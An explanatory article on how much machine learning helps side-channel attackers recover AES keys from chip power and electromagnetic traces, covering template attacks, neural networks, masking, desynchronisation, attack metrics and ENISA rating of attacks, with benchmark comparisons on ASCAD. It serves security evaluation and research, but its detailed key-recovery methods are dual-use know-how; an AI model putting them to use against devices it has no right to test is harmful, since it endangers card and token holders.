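# How much machine learning helps attackers break cryptography and hardware, and how to measure it

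## Side-channel attacks, template attacks and how success is scored

A side-channel attack recovers a secret, most often a cryptographic key, from a physical by-product of computation, such as the power a chip draws, the electromagnetic field around it, or the time it takes to respond. The attacker studies the device that runs the cipher rather than the cipher's mathematics. The threat is greatest for small devices that strangers can get hold of, such as payment cards and security tokens.

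Intelligence services exploited side channels long before academics published on them. Picek (2025), in *A Deep Dive into Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis*, mentions a microphone that MI5, the British security service, placed near the Egyptian embassy's cipher machine in 1965 to work out its rotor positions. The open literature starts with timing attacks in 1996 and power attacks in 1999. The template attack, still the standard classical method, dates from 2002, and deep-learning attacks date from 2016. Picek, Perin and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, counted 183 papers on deep-learning side-channel attacks over six years. Template attacks and neural networks both recover keys from physical measurements, so researchers can compare them directly if they use the same measure of success.

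### Keys, bits and power

A cipher scrambles a message using a public procedure and a secret number, the key. The most widely used cipher is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which protects web traffic and card payments. Its shortest keys are 128 bits long, so there are about 3.4 × 10^38 of them, and someone trying them in turn would have to go through half on average. That makes guessing whole keys impractical, and even the best known shortcut reduces the work by a factor of less than eight, according to Gammell, Raghunathan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables*.

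A chip running AES uses energy when its transistors switch. When a new value overwrites an old one in a register, the power drawn depends on how many bits flip, a count called the Hamming distance. In many microcontrollers the wires return to a fixed state before each transfer, so the count depends only on the number of 1s in the new value, its Hamming weight. Gammell and colleagues describe a device that charges every wire to 1 before each write and then drains the wires that should hold a 0, so its energy use rises with the number of 0s. In each case, a power reading is a noisy count of bits in the data.

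The number of 1s in a byte, its Hamming weight, is usually not enough to identify the byte, since 70 of the 256 possible bytes contain exactly four 1s. Even a noise-free reading of the Hamming weight gives only about 2.5 of a byte's 8 bits on average, and real readings include noise from the rest of the chip and from the measuring equipment. The attacker therefore needs to combine many observations. A trace is one recorded measurement of the device during one run of the computation. It is a list of numbers, called samples, and can contain from a few hundred to more than a million of them.

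The attacker also needs a way to split the problem into pieces. Gammell and colleagues use a careless password check to show how much this helps. Eight lowercase letters allow about 209 billion passwords. But if the check stops at the first wrong letter, it takes slightly longer with each additional correct letter, so the attacker can find the letters one by one, with at most 26 tries each, or 208 in all.

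AES allows the same division. A 128-bit key consists of 16 bytes. Early in the encryption the chip combines each key byte $k$ with a byte $w$ of the message, using the bitwise exclusive-or operation $\oplus$, and looks the result up in a fixed public table, the S-box:

$$y = \mathrm{Sbox}(k \oplus w)$$

Hardware designers take care to keep the key itself from directly influencing the power, but the chip must handle $y$. The table is reversible, so anyone who knows $w$ and $y$ can compute $k$. The attacker faces 16 searches among 256 candidates each, instead of one search among 2^128 keys.

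Suppose now that the attacker has a statistical model that takes a trace $x$ and assigns a probability $\hat p(y \mid x)$ to each of the 256 values $y$ could have had. After a single trace these probabilities barely differ from 1/256. But the message changes from run to run while the key stays fixed. For every trace, the right key candidate implies the value of $y$ that the chip really handled, and a wrong candidate implies some unrelated value. The attacker gives each candidate a score by adding up logarithms over all the traces:

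$$\mathrm{score}(k) = \sum_i \log \hat p\big(\mathrm{Sbox}(k \oplus w_i) \mid x_i\big)$$

A small advantage per trace adds up over many traces, so the correct key candidate rises in the ranking, and the attacker picks the candidate with the highest score. A template attack and a neural network can both use this calculation, but they estimate $\hat p$ differently.

### Learning the leakage on a copy

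A direct attack uses no learned model. The attacker assumes a rule, for instance that power follows Hamming weight, and tests each key candidate against it, which can take millions of measurements according to Picek and colleagues. A profiled attack replaces the assumed rule with a learned one and has two phases. In the profiling phase, the attacker encrypts messages on a copy of the target under chosen keys, and so knows the true $y$ behind every trace. The attacker fits the model to these profiling traces. In the attack phase, the attacker records attack traces from the victim's device, whose key is unknown, and feeds them to the model, which sometimes needs only one.

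Collecting profiling traces takes time on a machine the attacker owns, while collecting attack traces requires access to someone else's. Scores in this field mostly measure the number of attack traces needed, so a method can score well even if it used many profiling traces.

Profiling assumes that the attacker has a good copy of the target device. Gammell and colleagues think this assumption almost certainly overstates what real attackers can do, because two chips of the same type differ in how they were manufactured and in their environment. Security evaluators still use it because it gives an upper bound on how vulnerable a device is.

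Chari, Rao and Rohatgi, in *Template Attacks*, introduced the classical version. Earlier methods had treated noise as a hindrance, and the template attack models it. For each of the 256 values of $y$, the attacker collects the profiling traces in which that value occurred and computes two things: the mean $\mu_y$, which is the average trace, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_y$, which records how much each sample varies around its mean and how the samples vary together. The pair defines a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, and this is the template for $y$. Given an attack trace, the attacker reads off how probable the trace would be under each template and turns the answer round with Bayes' rule:

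$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \frac{\mathcal N(x;\, \mu_y, \Sigma_y)\; p(y)}{\sum_{y'} \mathcal N(x;\, \mu_{y'}, \Sigma_{y'})\; p(y')}$$

Chari and colleagues called the template attack the strongest side-channel attack possible in an information-theoretic sense. That holds if the leakage is Gaussian and the attacker has estimated the templates well, but either condition can fail.

Templates are hard to estimate from long traces. With 1,000 samples per trace, each template needs 1,000 means and 500,500 distinct covariance entries, so the full set of 256 templates contains about 128 million numbers. The formula also requires the inverse of each estimated covariance matrix, which does not exist unless the attacker has more than 1,000 traces for each value of $y$, or over a quarter of a million in total. Attackers therefore shorten the traces first. They either keep only a few points of interest, the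 samples that carry information about the secret, or compress each trace into a few weighted combinations of samples called principal components. With five points, a template has 20 numbers. Choudary and Kuhn, in *Efficient Template Attacks*, pooled the covariance estimates so that all 256 values share one matrix, and extracted more information with less computation. The attacker still has to choose the points, and a poor choice discards useful leakage.

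A neural network estimates $\hat p(y \mid x)$ directly. It is a function with many adjustable parameters that takes a trace as input and outputs 256 probabilities that sum to one. During profiling, an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters, trace by trace, so that the network assigns a higher probability to the value that occurred. Machine-learning researchers call such a function a classifier. Prouff, Strullu and colleagues (2018), who introduced the ASCAD benchmark in *Study of Deep Learning Techniques for Side-Channel Analysis*, pointed out that the template attack can also be described as a classification problem with a learning phase.

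The template attack and the neural network estimate the same 256 probabilities. The template attack models how values produce traces and then inverts that model. The network learns to map traces to probabilities directly, and doesn't need to assume that leakage follows a bell curve. It can also take the whole long trace as input, without inverting a matrix or choosing points beforehand. Bronchain, Durvaux and colleagues note in *Efficient Profiled Side-Channel Analysis of Masked Implementations, Extended* that even a network with a single intermediate layer can approximate the true probabilities arbitrarily closely if the layer is large enough, but that it may need more profiling data than a method with the right assumptions built in.

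### Masking and desynchronisation

Manufacturers have two main defences. One is masking, which splits each secret value into random shares and computes only on the shares. Suppose the secret is a single bit, and handling a 1 raises the device's power consumption by one unit. Without masking, the average reading reveals the bit. With masking, the chip draws a random bit and handles that bit at one moment and the exclusive-or of the random bit and the secret at another. A secret 0 then appears as the pair (0,0) or (1,1), and a secret 1 as (0,1) or (1,0). The average reading at each moment is one half whatever the secret, so an attacker has to combine the two readings, which match only when the secret is 0.

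A byte with two shares has 256 such pairs for every secret value, so the traces for that value follow a mixture of 256 bell curves. A simple template performs badly here because the mean trace is the same for all 256 secret values. The remaining difference is in how distant samples vary together, which a single Gaussian describes crudely and a shared covariance matrix erases. An attacker who knows the random masks while profiling can instead build separate templates for each share, 512 in all, and combine them. An attacker who does not know the masks has to find the two times at which the shares leak, and the rule that joins them, from traces labelled only with $y$. A neural network can in principle learn both.

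Masking also weakens the signal for every kind of attack. Bronchain and colleagues give a lower bound on the number of attack traces that is inversely proportional to the product of the information each share leaks. If each share leaks a tenth of a bit per trace, two shares together supply about a hundredth of a bit and three about a thousandth, so the bound rises tenfold with every share added. The computation needed to work on the shares grows only with the square of their number, so adding shares burdens the attacker more than the designer. The guarantee depends on noise and on the shares leaking independently. On a device with very little noise, an attacker can nearly read off both shares and recombine them, so masking achieves little.

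Desynchronisation, the other defence, shifts events in time from trace to trace, for example through random delays. It can also happen by accident, through a measurement fault. Templates require a given sample, say sample 400, to record the same event in every trace. Suppose an event lasts one sample and the delays spread it evenly over 50 positions. At any one of those positions, the difference between two mean traces falls to a fiftieth of its former size, while the noise stays the same. Each trace still contains the information, but a method that compares traces at a fixed sample misses the event in 49 traces out of 50.

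Picek and colleagues group desynchronisation with added noise as "hiding", and observe that in theory an attacker with unlimited traces can always defeat it. Classical attackers usually try to realign the traces first. Neural networks can instead learn to cope with the delays if the training set is large enough, according to *Perceived Information Revisited II* (Ito, Ueno and Homma, 2025). Convolutional networks, a design borrowed from image recognition, suit the task because they slide the same small filters along the whole trace and then summarise each stretch by its strongest or average response, so the exact position of an event matters less.

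### Scoring an attack

At the end of an attack on one key byte, the attacker has a ranked list of 256 candidates. The rank of the true key byte is its position on that list. Since the result varies with the particular traces, researchers repeat the attack on many random draws and report one of two summaries:

- The success rate is the share of attacks in which the true byte comes first.
- Guessing entropy is the average rank of the true byte. It equals 1 when the attack recovers the byte every time, and sits around 128 when the attacker has learned nothing.

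Most comparisons between methods report the number of attack traces at which guessing entropy reaches 1. Guessing entropy and success rate are related, but neither determines the other. Ito and colleagues give bounds showing that, at a 90% success rate, guessing entropy can be anywhere from 1.1 to 26.5. The range is wide because, in the 10% of attacks that fail, the true byte may rank anywhere from second, where the attacker needs only one more guess, to last.

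Accuracy, the usual metric in machine learning, is a poor measure of how well a side-channel attack works. It is the share of single traces on which the network's top choice for $y$ is correct, whereas an attacker combines many traces and needs only slight evidence for the correct key from each. *Perceived Information Revisited* (Ito, Ueno and Homma, 2022) mentions the extreme case of a network with 0% accuracy that could still recover the key.

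Two further measures come from information theory and count bits per trace. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about $y$ that a trace provides to an ideal observer who knows the true probabilities. It is a property of the device. Nobody knows the true probabilities of a real device, though, so nobody can compute its mutual information exactly. Renauld and colleagues proposed a substitute in 2011, which CESCA Lab's *What is Perceived Information?* explains for beginners. Perceived information counts the bits that a particular model extracts. For a byte whose values are all equally likely,

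$$\mathrm{PI} = 8 + \text{average of } \log_2 \hat p(y \mid x)$$

where the average runs over fresh traces, and $y$ is the value that really occurred in each. A model that always assigns the true value a probability of 1/256 has learned nothing and scores 0. One that assigns it 1/128 scores 1 bit. A model that is confidently wrong can score below zero: a probability of 1/1024 for the true value gives −2.

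Perceived information never exceeds mutual information, and equals it only when the model is perfect. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning for Side-Channel Analysis*, by Masure, Dumas and Prouff, showed that the negative log-likelihood, which most networks already minimise in training, is 8 bits minus the perceived information on the same data. With enough profiling traces, ordinary training therefore pushes a network towards the most informative model its design allows.

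### How many traces an attack needs

Bits per trace translate into a number of traces. de Chérisey, Guilley and colleagues (2019), in *Best Information is Most Successful*, treated the side channel as a noisy communication line along which the device transmits its key, and asked how much information has to arrive before a receiver can name the key with a given probability $\beta$. For a key byte the answer is

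$$f(\beta) = 8 - (1-\beta)\log_2 255 - H_2(\beta)$$

where $H_2(\beta) = -\beta\log_2\beta - (1-\beta)\log_2(1-\beta)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $\beta$. Certainty requires all 8 bits. An attacker content to fail now and then needs fewer, and the formula subtracts two allowances. One covers the doubt about which of the other 255 values is right when the attack fails, and the other the doubt about whether it has failed. At $\beta = 1/256$, blind guessing, $f$ is zero.

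At 80% success the allowances are 1.60 and 0.72 bits, so $f$ is about 5.68 bits. Since each trace adds at most its share of information, the number of attack traces must be at least $f(\beta)$ divided by the information per trace. In practice researchers put perceived information in the denominator:

$$N \ge \frac{f(\beta)}{\mathrm{PI}}$$

A model that extracts 0.05 bit per trace then needs at least 114 traces (5.68 / 0.05 = 113.6). A model that extracts 0.1 bit per trace needs at least 57. The table gives the same calculation for other success rates.

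| Success rate for one byte | Bits needed, f(β) | Traces at 0.05 bit each | Traces at 0.1 bit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.00 | 61 | 31 |
| 80% | 5.68 | 114 | 57 |
| 90% | 6.73 | 135 | 68 |
| 100% | 8.00 | 160 | 80 |

Doubling the information per trace halves the number of traces an attack needs, so a small improvement in a model matters most when leakage is faint. Going from 0.001 to 0.002 bits per trace saves thousands of traces, while going from 1 bit to 2 saves only three traces.

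de Chérisey and colleagues proved the inequality only for mutual information, where it holds for every possible attack. Their lower bound on the number of traces can be close to the true minimum. In one very noisy example it was 1.3 million, and the best attack needed about 1.5 million. Masure and colleagues conjectured that a similar inequality would hold for perceived information, but Ito and colleagues found a counterexample. Squaring every probability a network outputs, then rescaling each list to sum to one, doubles every candidate's score, apart from a correction that is the same for all candidates. The ranking of keys and the success rate therefore don't change. Perceived information can still fall steeply, because the network is now overconfident and the penalty is severe on traces where it is wrong.

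An overconfident network can thus need fewer traces than its perceived information implies. Perin, Wu and Picek, who used the estimate at 80% success in *Exploring Feature Selection Scenarios for Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* (2022), note that even models with negative perceived information sometimes recover the key. In 2022, Ito and colleagues proposed rescaling the probabilities to the most favourable level of confidence before computing the score. They later proved that the inequality holds for this corrected score when the rescaled model matches the true probabilities given what its earlier layers extract from the trace. Without that condition, the 114 and 57 traces above are good estimates for a well-calibrated model, but an actual attack can succeed with fewer.

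Many papers attack a single byte of the key, and Picek and colleagues consider recovering one byte generally enough to argue that an implementation is weak. Recovering a whole AES key is harder. If an attacker has an 80% chance of getting each of the 16 bytes right at the first attempt, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 16 right is less than 3%. The attacker can make up part of the difference by trying further keys in order of likelihood. Evaluators estimate how many tries that takes by combining the 16 separate lists of candidate byte values, and *GE vs GM* (Rădulescu, Popescu and Choudary, 2022) studies this calculation. To get the whole key at the first attempt 80% of the time, the attacker needs a success rate of about 98.6% on each byte. At 0.1 bit per trace, that raises the minimum from 57 traces to 78, as long as the same traces serve for all 16 bytes and each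 byte leaks equally.

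## What uplift means and what it is measured against

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with a tool and what the same attacker would achieve without it. The result without the tool is the baseline. If a neural network recovers a key byte from 100 attack traces, that number describes only how well the network works. Measuring uplift also requires a baseline, such as a template attack that needs 300 traces to recover the same byte.

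Requiring the same attacker rules out some comparisons that look reasonable. If the network trains on 50,000 profiling traces and the template attack on 5,000, the gap in their results is partly due to the extra data. If one attacker knows the random masks while profiling and the other doesn't, the gap is partly due to that knowledge.

### Four kinds of uplift

A tool can help an attacker in four ways:

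- It can reduce the number of attack traces, which matters most when the attacker has the victim's device only briefly or the device limits how often it will run.
- It can reduce the profiling traces or the computing needed to build the model.
- It can reduce the expertise and labour an attack takes, so that less skilled people can carry it out or skilled people can attack more devices.
- It can open up targets that attackers could not break at all without it.

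A tool may do well on one of these and badly on another. *Strive to Fail* (Rezaeezade, 2026), a doctoral thesis on deep learning for security evaluation laboratories, describes an example. Networks learn directly from traces, which spares evaluators much manual preparation. But evaluators then have to search for good network settings and cope with unstable training and overfitting, where a network learns its training traces too closely and does badly on new ones.

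Claims about newly breakable targets need the most evidence, because they imply that every other method fails. *A Review and Comparison of AI Enhanced Side Channel Analysis* (Panoff, Yu and colleagues, 2022) collected published results on ASCAD, including versions artificially desynchronised by random shifts. With shifts of up to 50 samples, a template attack on principal components needed 4,000 attack traces, while the best later networks needed 150 to 200. With shifts of up to 100 samples, the template attack never recovered the key, but five later networks did with 270 to 1,000 traces.

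The results show a saving of twentyfold or more compared with one template attack at the smaller shift. They don't show that only networks can break the traces with larger shifts, because the comparison includes no other classical method, and classical attackers can try realigning the traces first.

### Three baselines

The obvious baseline is the method a typical attacker would use, such as a standard template attack not tailored to the device. It is the right choice for predicting how a new tool changes the threat from ordinary attackers, but it is hard to define. In *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies*, Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues point out that "practical" is a somewhat subjective word whose meaning changes over time. As typical attackers adopt new tools, the baseline improves.

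Another baseline is the best published classical attack. Comparing against it shows whether machine learning adds anything that a determined expert couldn't get by other means. Azouaoui and colleagues recommend that evaluators start from a worst-case attacker, who knows the design and the masks while profiling, and then remove capabilities one at a time, recording how much harder the attack becomes. Someone measuring uplift can take a template attack and a neural network through these steps, giving both the same knowledge at each one.

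The last baseline is the theoretical limit, the smallest number of traces from which any attack could succeed. The inequality given earlier puts a lower bound on that number. *Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations* (2021) tightens the bound for masked devices by computing the mutual information numerically, where earlier work used a looser theoretical ceiling. The calculation assumes Gaussian noise of known strength, so on a real chip the limit is only an estimate. Comparing an attack with the limit shows how much improvement is still possible. If templates need 300 traces and the limit is 250, even a perfect network could save at most 50 traces.

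The choice between these baselines can decide whether a result counts as uplift. In *Profiled Side-Channel Analysis in the Efficient Attacker Framework*, Picek, Heuser and colleagues (2022) found that a carefully tuned network could reduce the guessing entropy of an ASCAD key byte to below 20 with a single attack trace. Wu, Perin and Picek also describe single-measurement attacks on protected targets as impressive progress, and credit much of it to deep learning. Results like these from one trace are a very large gain over a simple template attack, which copes badly with masking.

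But Bronchain, Cassiers and Standaert (2021), in *Give Me 5 Minutes*, recovered the full ASCAD key from one trace using well-known techniques and no neural network. Profiling and attack together took less than five minutes. Measured in attack traces against that baseline, the network's uplift is zero, and no network could do better because every attack needs at least one trace.

The classical result is the stronger of the two. A guessing entropy of 20 is not enough to recover the key. If the true byte ranked twentieth in all 16 lists, at least about 20^16 (2^69) whole keys would rank ahead of the right one. The network could still offer another kind of uplift, for example if it needed less knowledge of the masks or less expert time.

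### What a threefold gain is worth

In a hypothetical example, a template attack on a device needs 300 traces for an 80% chance of getting each key byte right, and a neural network needs 100. The network needs a third as many traces, but how much that helps an attacker depends on how many times the device will run.

If the device allows 50 runs, neither attack reaches its target, though the network extracts more information than the templates. Suppose both attacks extract information at the lowest rate consistent with the inequality, about 0.057 bits per key byte per trace for the network and 0.019 for the templates. After 50 runs, the network has recovered at most about 45 of the key's 128 bits and the templates about 15. The remaining 83 or 113 bits are too many for an ordinary attacker to search, so the threefold gain does not help such an attacker here.

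The network could also succeed with slightly fewer than 100 traces. With 90, it could recover about 82 bits of the key, leaving about 46, few enough for ordinary computers to search. The templates would still leave about 101 bits.

If the device allows 200 runs, the network recovers the key and the template attack doesn't, so the threefold ratio understates the uplift. The uplift also depends on the attacker's other options. If several cards hold the same key and leak in the same way, two cards supply 400 traces and the template attack works again. The network then only reduces the number of cards needed from two to one.

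If the device allows unlimited runs, both attacks succeed and the network needs 200 fewer recordings. The EU's rules for rating attacks on smartcards offer one way to score that saving. Under *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, evaluators give an attack points for time, expertise, equipment and other factors, and a higher total means a harder attack. They score developing the attack ("identification") separately from repeating it on another device ("exploitation"), then add the two scores. For time, exploitation scores 0 if it takes less than an hour, 3 if less than a day, 4 if less than a week and 6 if less than a month. The table applies those brackets to the invented case.

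| Time per run | Templates, 300 runs | Network, 100 runs | Points saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5 minutes: 0 points | under 2 minutes: 0 points | 0 |
| 15 seconds | 75 minutes: 3 points | 25 minutes: 0 points | 3 |
| 1 minute | 5 hours: 3 points | 1 hour 40 minutes: 3 points | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 50 hours: 4 points | 17 hours: 3 points | 1 |

The gain in traces is the same in all four rows, but it changes the rating in only two. The rating also counts the time spent building the model, under identification. Building the templates in an afternoon scores 1 point, while tuning a network for two weeks scores 3. With those 2 extra points included, the network has a lower total than the templates only when a run takes 15 seconds.

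### Counting the cost of building the model

Picek, Heuser and their co-authors object that most comparisons fix the number of profiling traces arbitrarily, which lets an attacker make up for a poor model with more data. They add that a device may restrict how many runs a real attacker gets, and that at some point the effort exceeds what the secret is worth. Extra profiling traces can even weaken the attack if the network overfits to the device it was trained on and the victim's device differs slightly.

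Their Efficient Attacker Framework therefore looks for the least powerful attacker who can still succeed. The evaluator fixes three things in advance:

- the number of attack traces, $Q$;
- the threshold for success, for example a guessing entropy below 20;
- the largest number of network configurations the attacker may try, $H$. A configuration is a set of choices made before training, such as the number of layers.

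The evaluator then looks for the smallest number of profiling traces $N$ with which at least one configuration succeeds:

$$\min\{N : \mathrm{GE}_Q(N, h) < 20 \ \text{ for some configuration } h \in \{h_1, \dots, h_H\}\}$$

Here $\mathrm{GE}_Q(N,h)$ is the guessing entropy after $Q$ attack traces when a network with configuration $h$ is trained on $N$ profiling traces. In practice the evaluator starts with few profiling traces, tries up to $H$ configurations, and adds traces only if every configuration fails. When two models perform about equally well but need very different resources, the evaluator should report both models so the designer can see the trade-off.

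Picek and colleagues tested neural networks on two versions of ASCAD. On one version, with 40,000 profiling traces, the best of five networks needed about 3,100 attack traces to reach the threshold. The best of 50 needed about 1,000, with the same data and the same type of network. A researcher who tunes a network 50 times and compares it with a template attack set up once could therefore report a threefold gain that comes entirely from the tuning. More data did not reliably help. On the other version, many networks did better with 35,000 profiling traces than with 45,000.

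The framework is an incomplete measure of uplift. It counts tuning attempts but not the hours they take, so an attempt with a small network counts the same as one with a huge network. It also leaves out expertise. For the carefully tuned network, the team took designs that other researchers had already published for ASCAD and ran each 50 times, changing only one training setting. Those 50 attempts don't include the work of finding the designs, which an attacker facing an unfamiliar chip would have to do. The experiments also compared networks only with each other, so they provide no classical baseline, though the framework could accommodate template attacks, for instance by counting attempts at choosing points of interest.

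Panoff and colleagues instead combined both kinds of trace in one number, which they call Key Recovery Difficulty:

$$\mathrm{KRD} = \alpha P + \beta A^{\gamma}$$

$P$ is the number of profiling traces and $A$ the number of attack traces needed to recover the key. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much profiling traces and attack traces count toward the score. The exponent $\gamma$ makes each further attack trace count for more, since a longer attack takes more time and is more likely to be discovered. A lower score means an easier attack. The values used for demonstration are $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 1.1$.

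The metric changed their ranking of published attacks on ASCAD. A convolutional network that needed about 70 attack traces ranked first by attack traces alone, but the best method by Key Recovery Difficulty used far fewer real profiling traces and generated the rest with a second neural network. The formula doesn't count the training of that second network. Panoff and colleagues assumed the full set of 60,000 profiling traces where a paper didn't report its number, so some papers may have scored badly because they omitted it.

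With those weights, the score is close to the number of profiling traces. An attack with 60,000 profiling traces and 70 attack traces scores about 61,070, and cutting the attack traces from 70 to one lowers the score by less than 2%.

In the invented case, suppose the templates used 20,000 profiling traces and the network 50,000. The templates then score about 25,300 and the network about 51,600, so the network looks twice as hard to use despite its threefold advantage. If an attack trace counts 1,000 times as much as a profiling trace instead of ten times, the templates score about 551,000 and the network about 208,000. The ranking switches when $\beta$ is about 81. Someone who knows how much an attack trace should count on a particular device can use the formula to choose between the methods, but a ranking for devices in general depends on an arbitrary weight. The formula also ignores any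 hard limit on runs. The templates' score is the same whether the device allows 200 runs or a million, although with 200 the attack fails.

Neither measure covers expertise, which may be where a tool matters most, but ENISA's scale does. Evaluators class an attacker who can implement an attack from a newly published paper as an expert, and one who can follow an existing procedure as proficient. An expert adds 5 points to the score in identification and 4 in exploitation, while a proficient attacker adds 2 in each. A tool that let a proficient attacker do an expert's work in both phases would therefore lower the score by 5 points, enough to move a device from 31, the lowest score in the "High" resistance band, to 26, which is "Moderate". Cutting the number of attack traces threefold can cross at most one time bracket, which lowers the score by at most 3 points.

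## How many fewer measurements deep learning needs

In published comparisons, neural networks needed as many attack traces as a template attack in some cases and less than a hundredth as many in others. They gave no reduction on a chip that leaks strongly, roughly halved the count on a masked chip with well-aligned traces, and helped most where delays shifted the traces in time. Most of these figures date from 2018 to 2020. Researchers have since recovered key bytes from ASCAD, the main benchmark, with a single trace, so it can no longer show which of two good methods is better.

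### Claims before a common benchmark

Side-channel researchers used machine learning before they used deep networks. Prouff and colleagues mention an early finding that support vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates groups of traces, beat template attacks on very noisy traces. They also mention that random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were worth using when the attacker had few profiling traces with many samples in each.

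In 2016 Maghrebi, Portigliatti and Prouff reported, in *Breaking Cryptographic Implementations Using Deep Learning Techniques*, that convolutional networks could recover keys even from a masked implementation and could take in far more samples per trace than earlier methods. A year later Cagli, Dumas and Prouff trained a convolutional network on real traces and artificially distorted copies. It defeated clock jitter, a defence in which an unsteady clock stretches and squeezes each trace, without anyone realigning the traces first.

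Outsiders could not easily check these claims. Prouff and colleagues complained that authors often kept their network settings secret, which made the results impossible to reproduce. Prouff had co-written both papers, so the criticism also covered Prouff's own work. Neither paper had tested masking and misalignment together.

### How ASCAD works

Prouff and colleagues built ASCAD so that everyone could test on the same traces. They wrote a masked AES for an 8-bit microcontroller and recorded the chip's electromagnetic emissions during the cipher's first round, with 100,000 samples per trace. They released 60,000 traces, 50,000 for profiling and 10,000 for the attack. They checked that no single moment in a trace reveals the unmasked value. Attacks usually target the third key byte, because the designers fixed the masks of the first two at zero to give evaluators an easy starting point.

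The designers then cut each trace to 700 samples, less than 1% of the recording. They knew the masks, so they could compute where each share leaks and keep a window that covers both leaks. An attacker without the masks could not find the window this way. Wouters, Arribas and colleagues (2020) judge in *Revisiting a Methodology for Efficient CNN Architectures in Profiling Attacks* that this cut greatly simplified the task.

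To imitate desynchronisation, the designers shifted each trace by a random number of samples, up to 50 in one version and up to 100 in another. A later version has 200,000 profiling traces with varying keys. In *Not so Difficult in the End*, Wu, Perin and Picek see little difference in difficulty between the fixed-key and random-key versions.

ASCAD became the common benchmark largely because it is convenient. It includes the target's source code, the traces and example scripts, so researchers need no laboratory. The 700-sample traces are short enough to train on quickly, and the shifted versions let researchers report results at three levels of difficulty.

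### The founding comparison

Prouff and colleagues ran the first comparison on 50,000 profiling traces of 700 samples each. They trained each model on 45,000 traces and tested it on the other 5,000, repeated this ten times with different splits, and averaged the rank of the correct key byte.

The researchers compared several methods, including a template attack on principal components, convolutional networks, and a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. For the convolutional networks, they first tried three well-known image-recognition designs without adapting them. VGG-16 extracted the key information right away, but the two newer designs learned nothing useful. They then tuned a VGG-type network one setting at a time. All the benchmarks together took about 12 days on three graphics cards. The researchers could not explain most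 of the choices that worked, and did not claim that the result was optimal.

On aligned traces, the tuned convolutional network and the template attack did about equally well. With shifts of up to 100 samples, the template attack failed. The perceptron also did much worse on shifted traces, and the convolutional network did best.

In 2018, deep learning handled shifted traces much better than an unaided template attack, but neither broke the hardest version. Given 5,000 attack traces, an early version of the network ranked the correct byte about 40th on average for shifts up to 100, and wider filters brought the average rank below 10. In a later count, the tuned network did not reach a stable guessing entropy of 1 within 5,000 traces at either level of shift.

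### From strong leakage to shifted, masked traces

That later count comes from *Methodology for Efficient CNN Architectures in Profiling Attacks* (Zaid, Bossuet and colleagues, 2019), which introduced much smaller convolutional networks and tested them on four public datasets. It is the number of attack traces needed for guessing entropy to reach 1 and stay there, averaged over 100 random orderings of the traces.

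The table lists the targets roughly from easiest to hardest. The profiling traces are those the 2019 networks used. Zaid and colleagues quoted the results for the template attacks and the best earlier networks from previous papers.

| Target | Profiling traces | Samples per trace | Template attack | Earlier network | 2019 network | Templates ÷ 2019 network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA contest v4, masks known | 4,500 | 4,000 of 435,002 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
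| AES_HD, no protection, faint leakage | 50,000 | 1,250; templates used 50 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1,050 | 24 |
| AES_RD, random delays, no masking | 25,000 | 3,500 | over 500 | 10 | 5 | over 100 |
| ASCAD, aligned | 50,000 | 700 of 100,000, selected using the masks | 450 | 1,146 | 191 | 2.4 |
| ASCAD, shifts up to 50 | 50,000 | as above | 4,900 | over 5,000 | 244 | 20 |
| ASCAD, shifts up to 100 | 50,000 | as above | over 5,000 | over 5,000 | 270 | over 18 |

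On the first target, the signal is so clear that three traces are enough for either method, which leaves no room for improvement. The attacker knows the masks, and the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the variation due to the data with all other variation, is above 4. On the other three datasets it is below 0.02.

The 24-fold gain on AES_HD is harder to interpret. The target is an unprotected AES on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure, and its traces are aligned, so template attacks should work on it in principle. But the quoted template attack kept only the 50 samples that correlated best with the leakage, and Zaid and colleagues suggest that this discarded useful information. The count of 25,000 is also the total number of attack traces in the dataset, so it may only reflect where the traces ran out. An earlier network with more than 100 million adjustable parameters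 did no better than the templates, so deep learning brought no gain on this target until someone found a network that suited it.

The ratio is largest for AES_RD. The chip inserts random delays as it runs, and Wouters and colleagues found traces shifted by at least 1,000 samples, out of 3,500 in each trace. Template attacks are unlikely to succeed on traces this misaligned, while an earlier network needed only 10 traces. A fairer classical baseline would first undo the delays, but the table doesn't include one.

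On aligned ASCAD traces, the gain over templates is a little over twofold, and even that may be too high. Zaid and colleagues say the template attack they quote used 50 principal components, but Prouff and colleagues got their best aligned result with 10. If the 450 traces quoted for templates come from the 50-component version, the 2019 network beat a weaker template attack than the best one Prouff and colleagues reported.

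The same row shows that the original network needed two and a half times as many traces as the templates, although Prouff and colleagues had found the two about equal. These results can both be true because Prouff and colleagues compared how average rank fell as traces accumulated, and two such curves can stay close over a long range yet settle at their final value after very different numbers of traces.

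Shifting the traces raised the number that the 2019 networks needed from 191 to 270, while the number that template attacks needed rose more than tenfold. Even with the lower template figure that Panoff and colleagues give for the smaller shift, the networks needed about a sixteenth as many traces.

The convolutional network's 20-fold reduction in measurements depends on the attacker not realigning the traces before the template attack. ASCAD's shifts are artificial. Prouff and colleagues had little trouble aligning the original recordings, because the chip's clock was stable, and they then shifted each whole trace by a single random number. A realignment method therefore has only one number to estimate per trace.

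### Checking the published networks

Wouters and colleagues reran the experiments on the same data, using the code that Zaid and colleagues had published. They trained each network ten times, with different splits of the profiling traces and different random starting values.

The small networks recovered the keys, but they could have been smaller. Wouters and colleagues found that the first layer did little more than rescale the traces. When they rescaled the traces beforehand and removed that layer, the networks had 52% fewer parameters on average and performed about as well.

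Wouters and colleagues found other problems with the 2019 work. The published training settings for ASCAD with shifts up to 100 did not work for them, so they used their own. On aligned ASCAD traces, the network sometimes failed to learn at all, depending on its random starting values. They also couldn't establish where the reduced DPA contest dataset came from.

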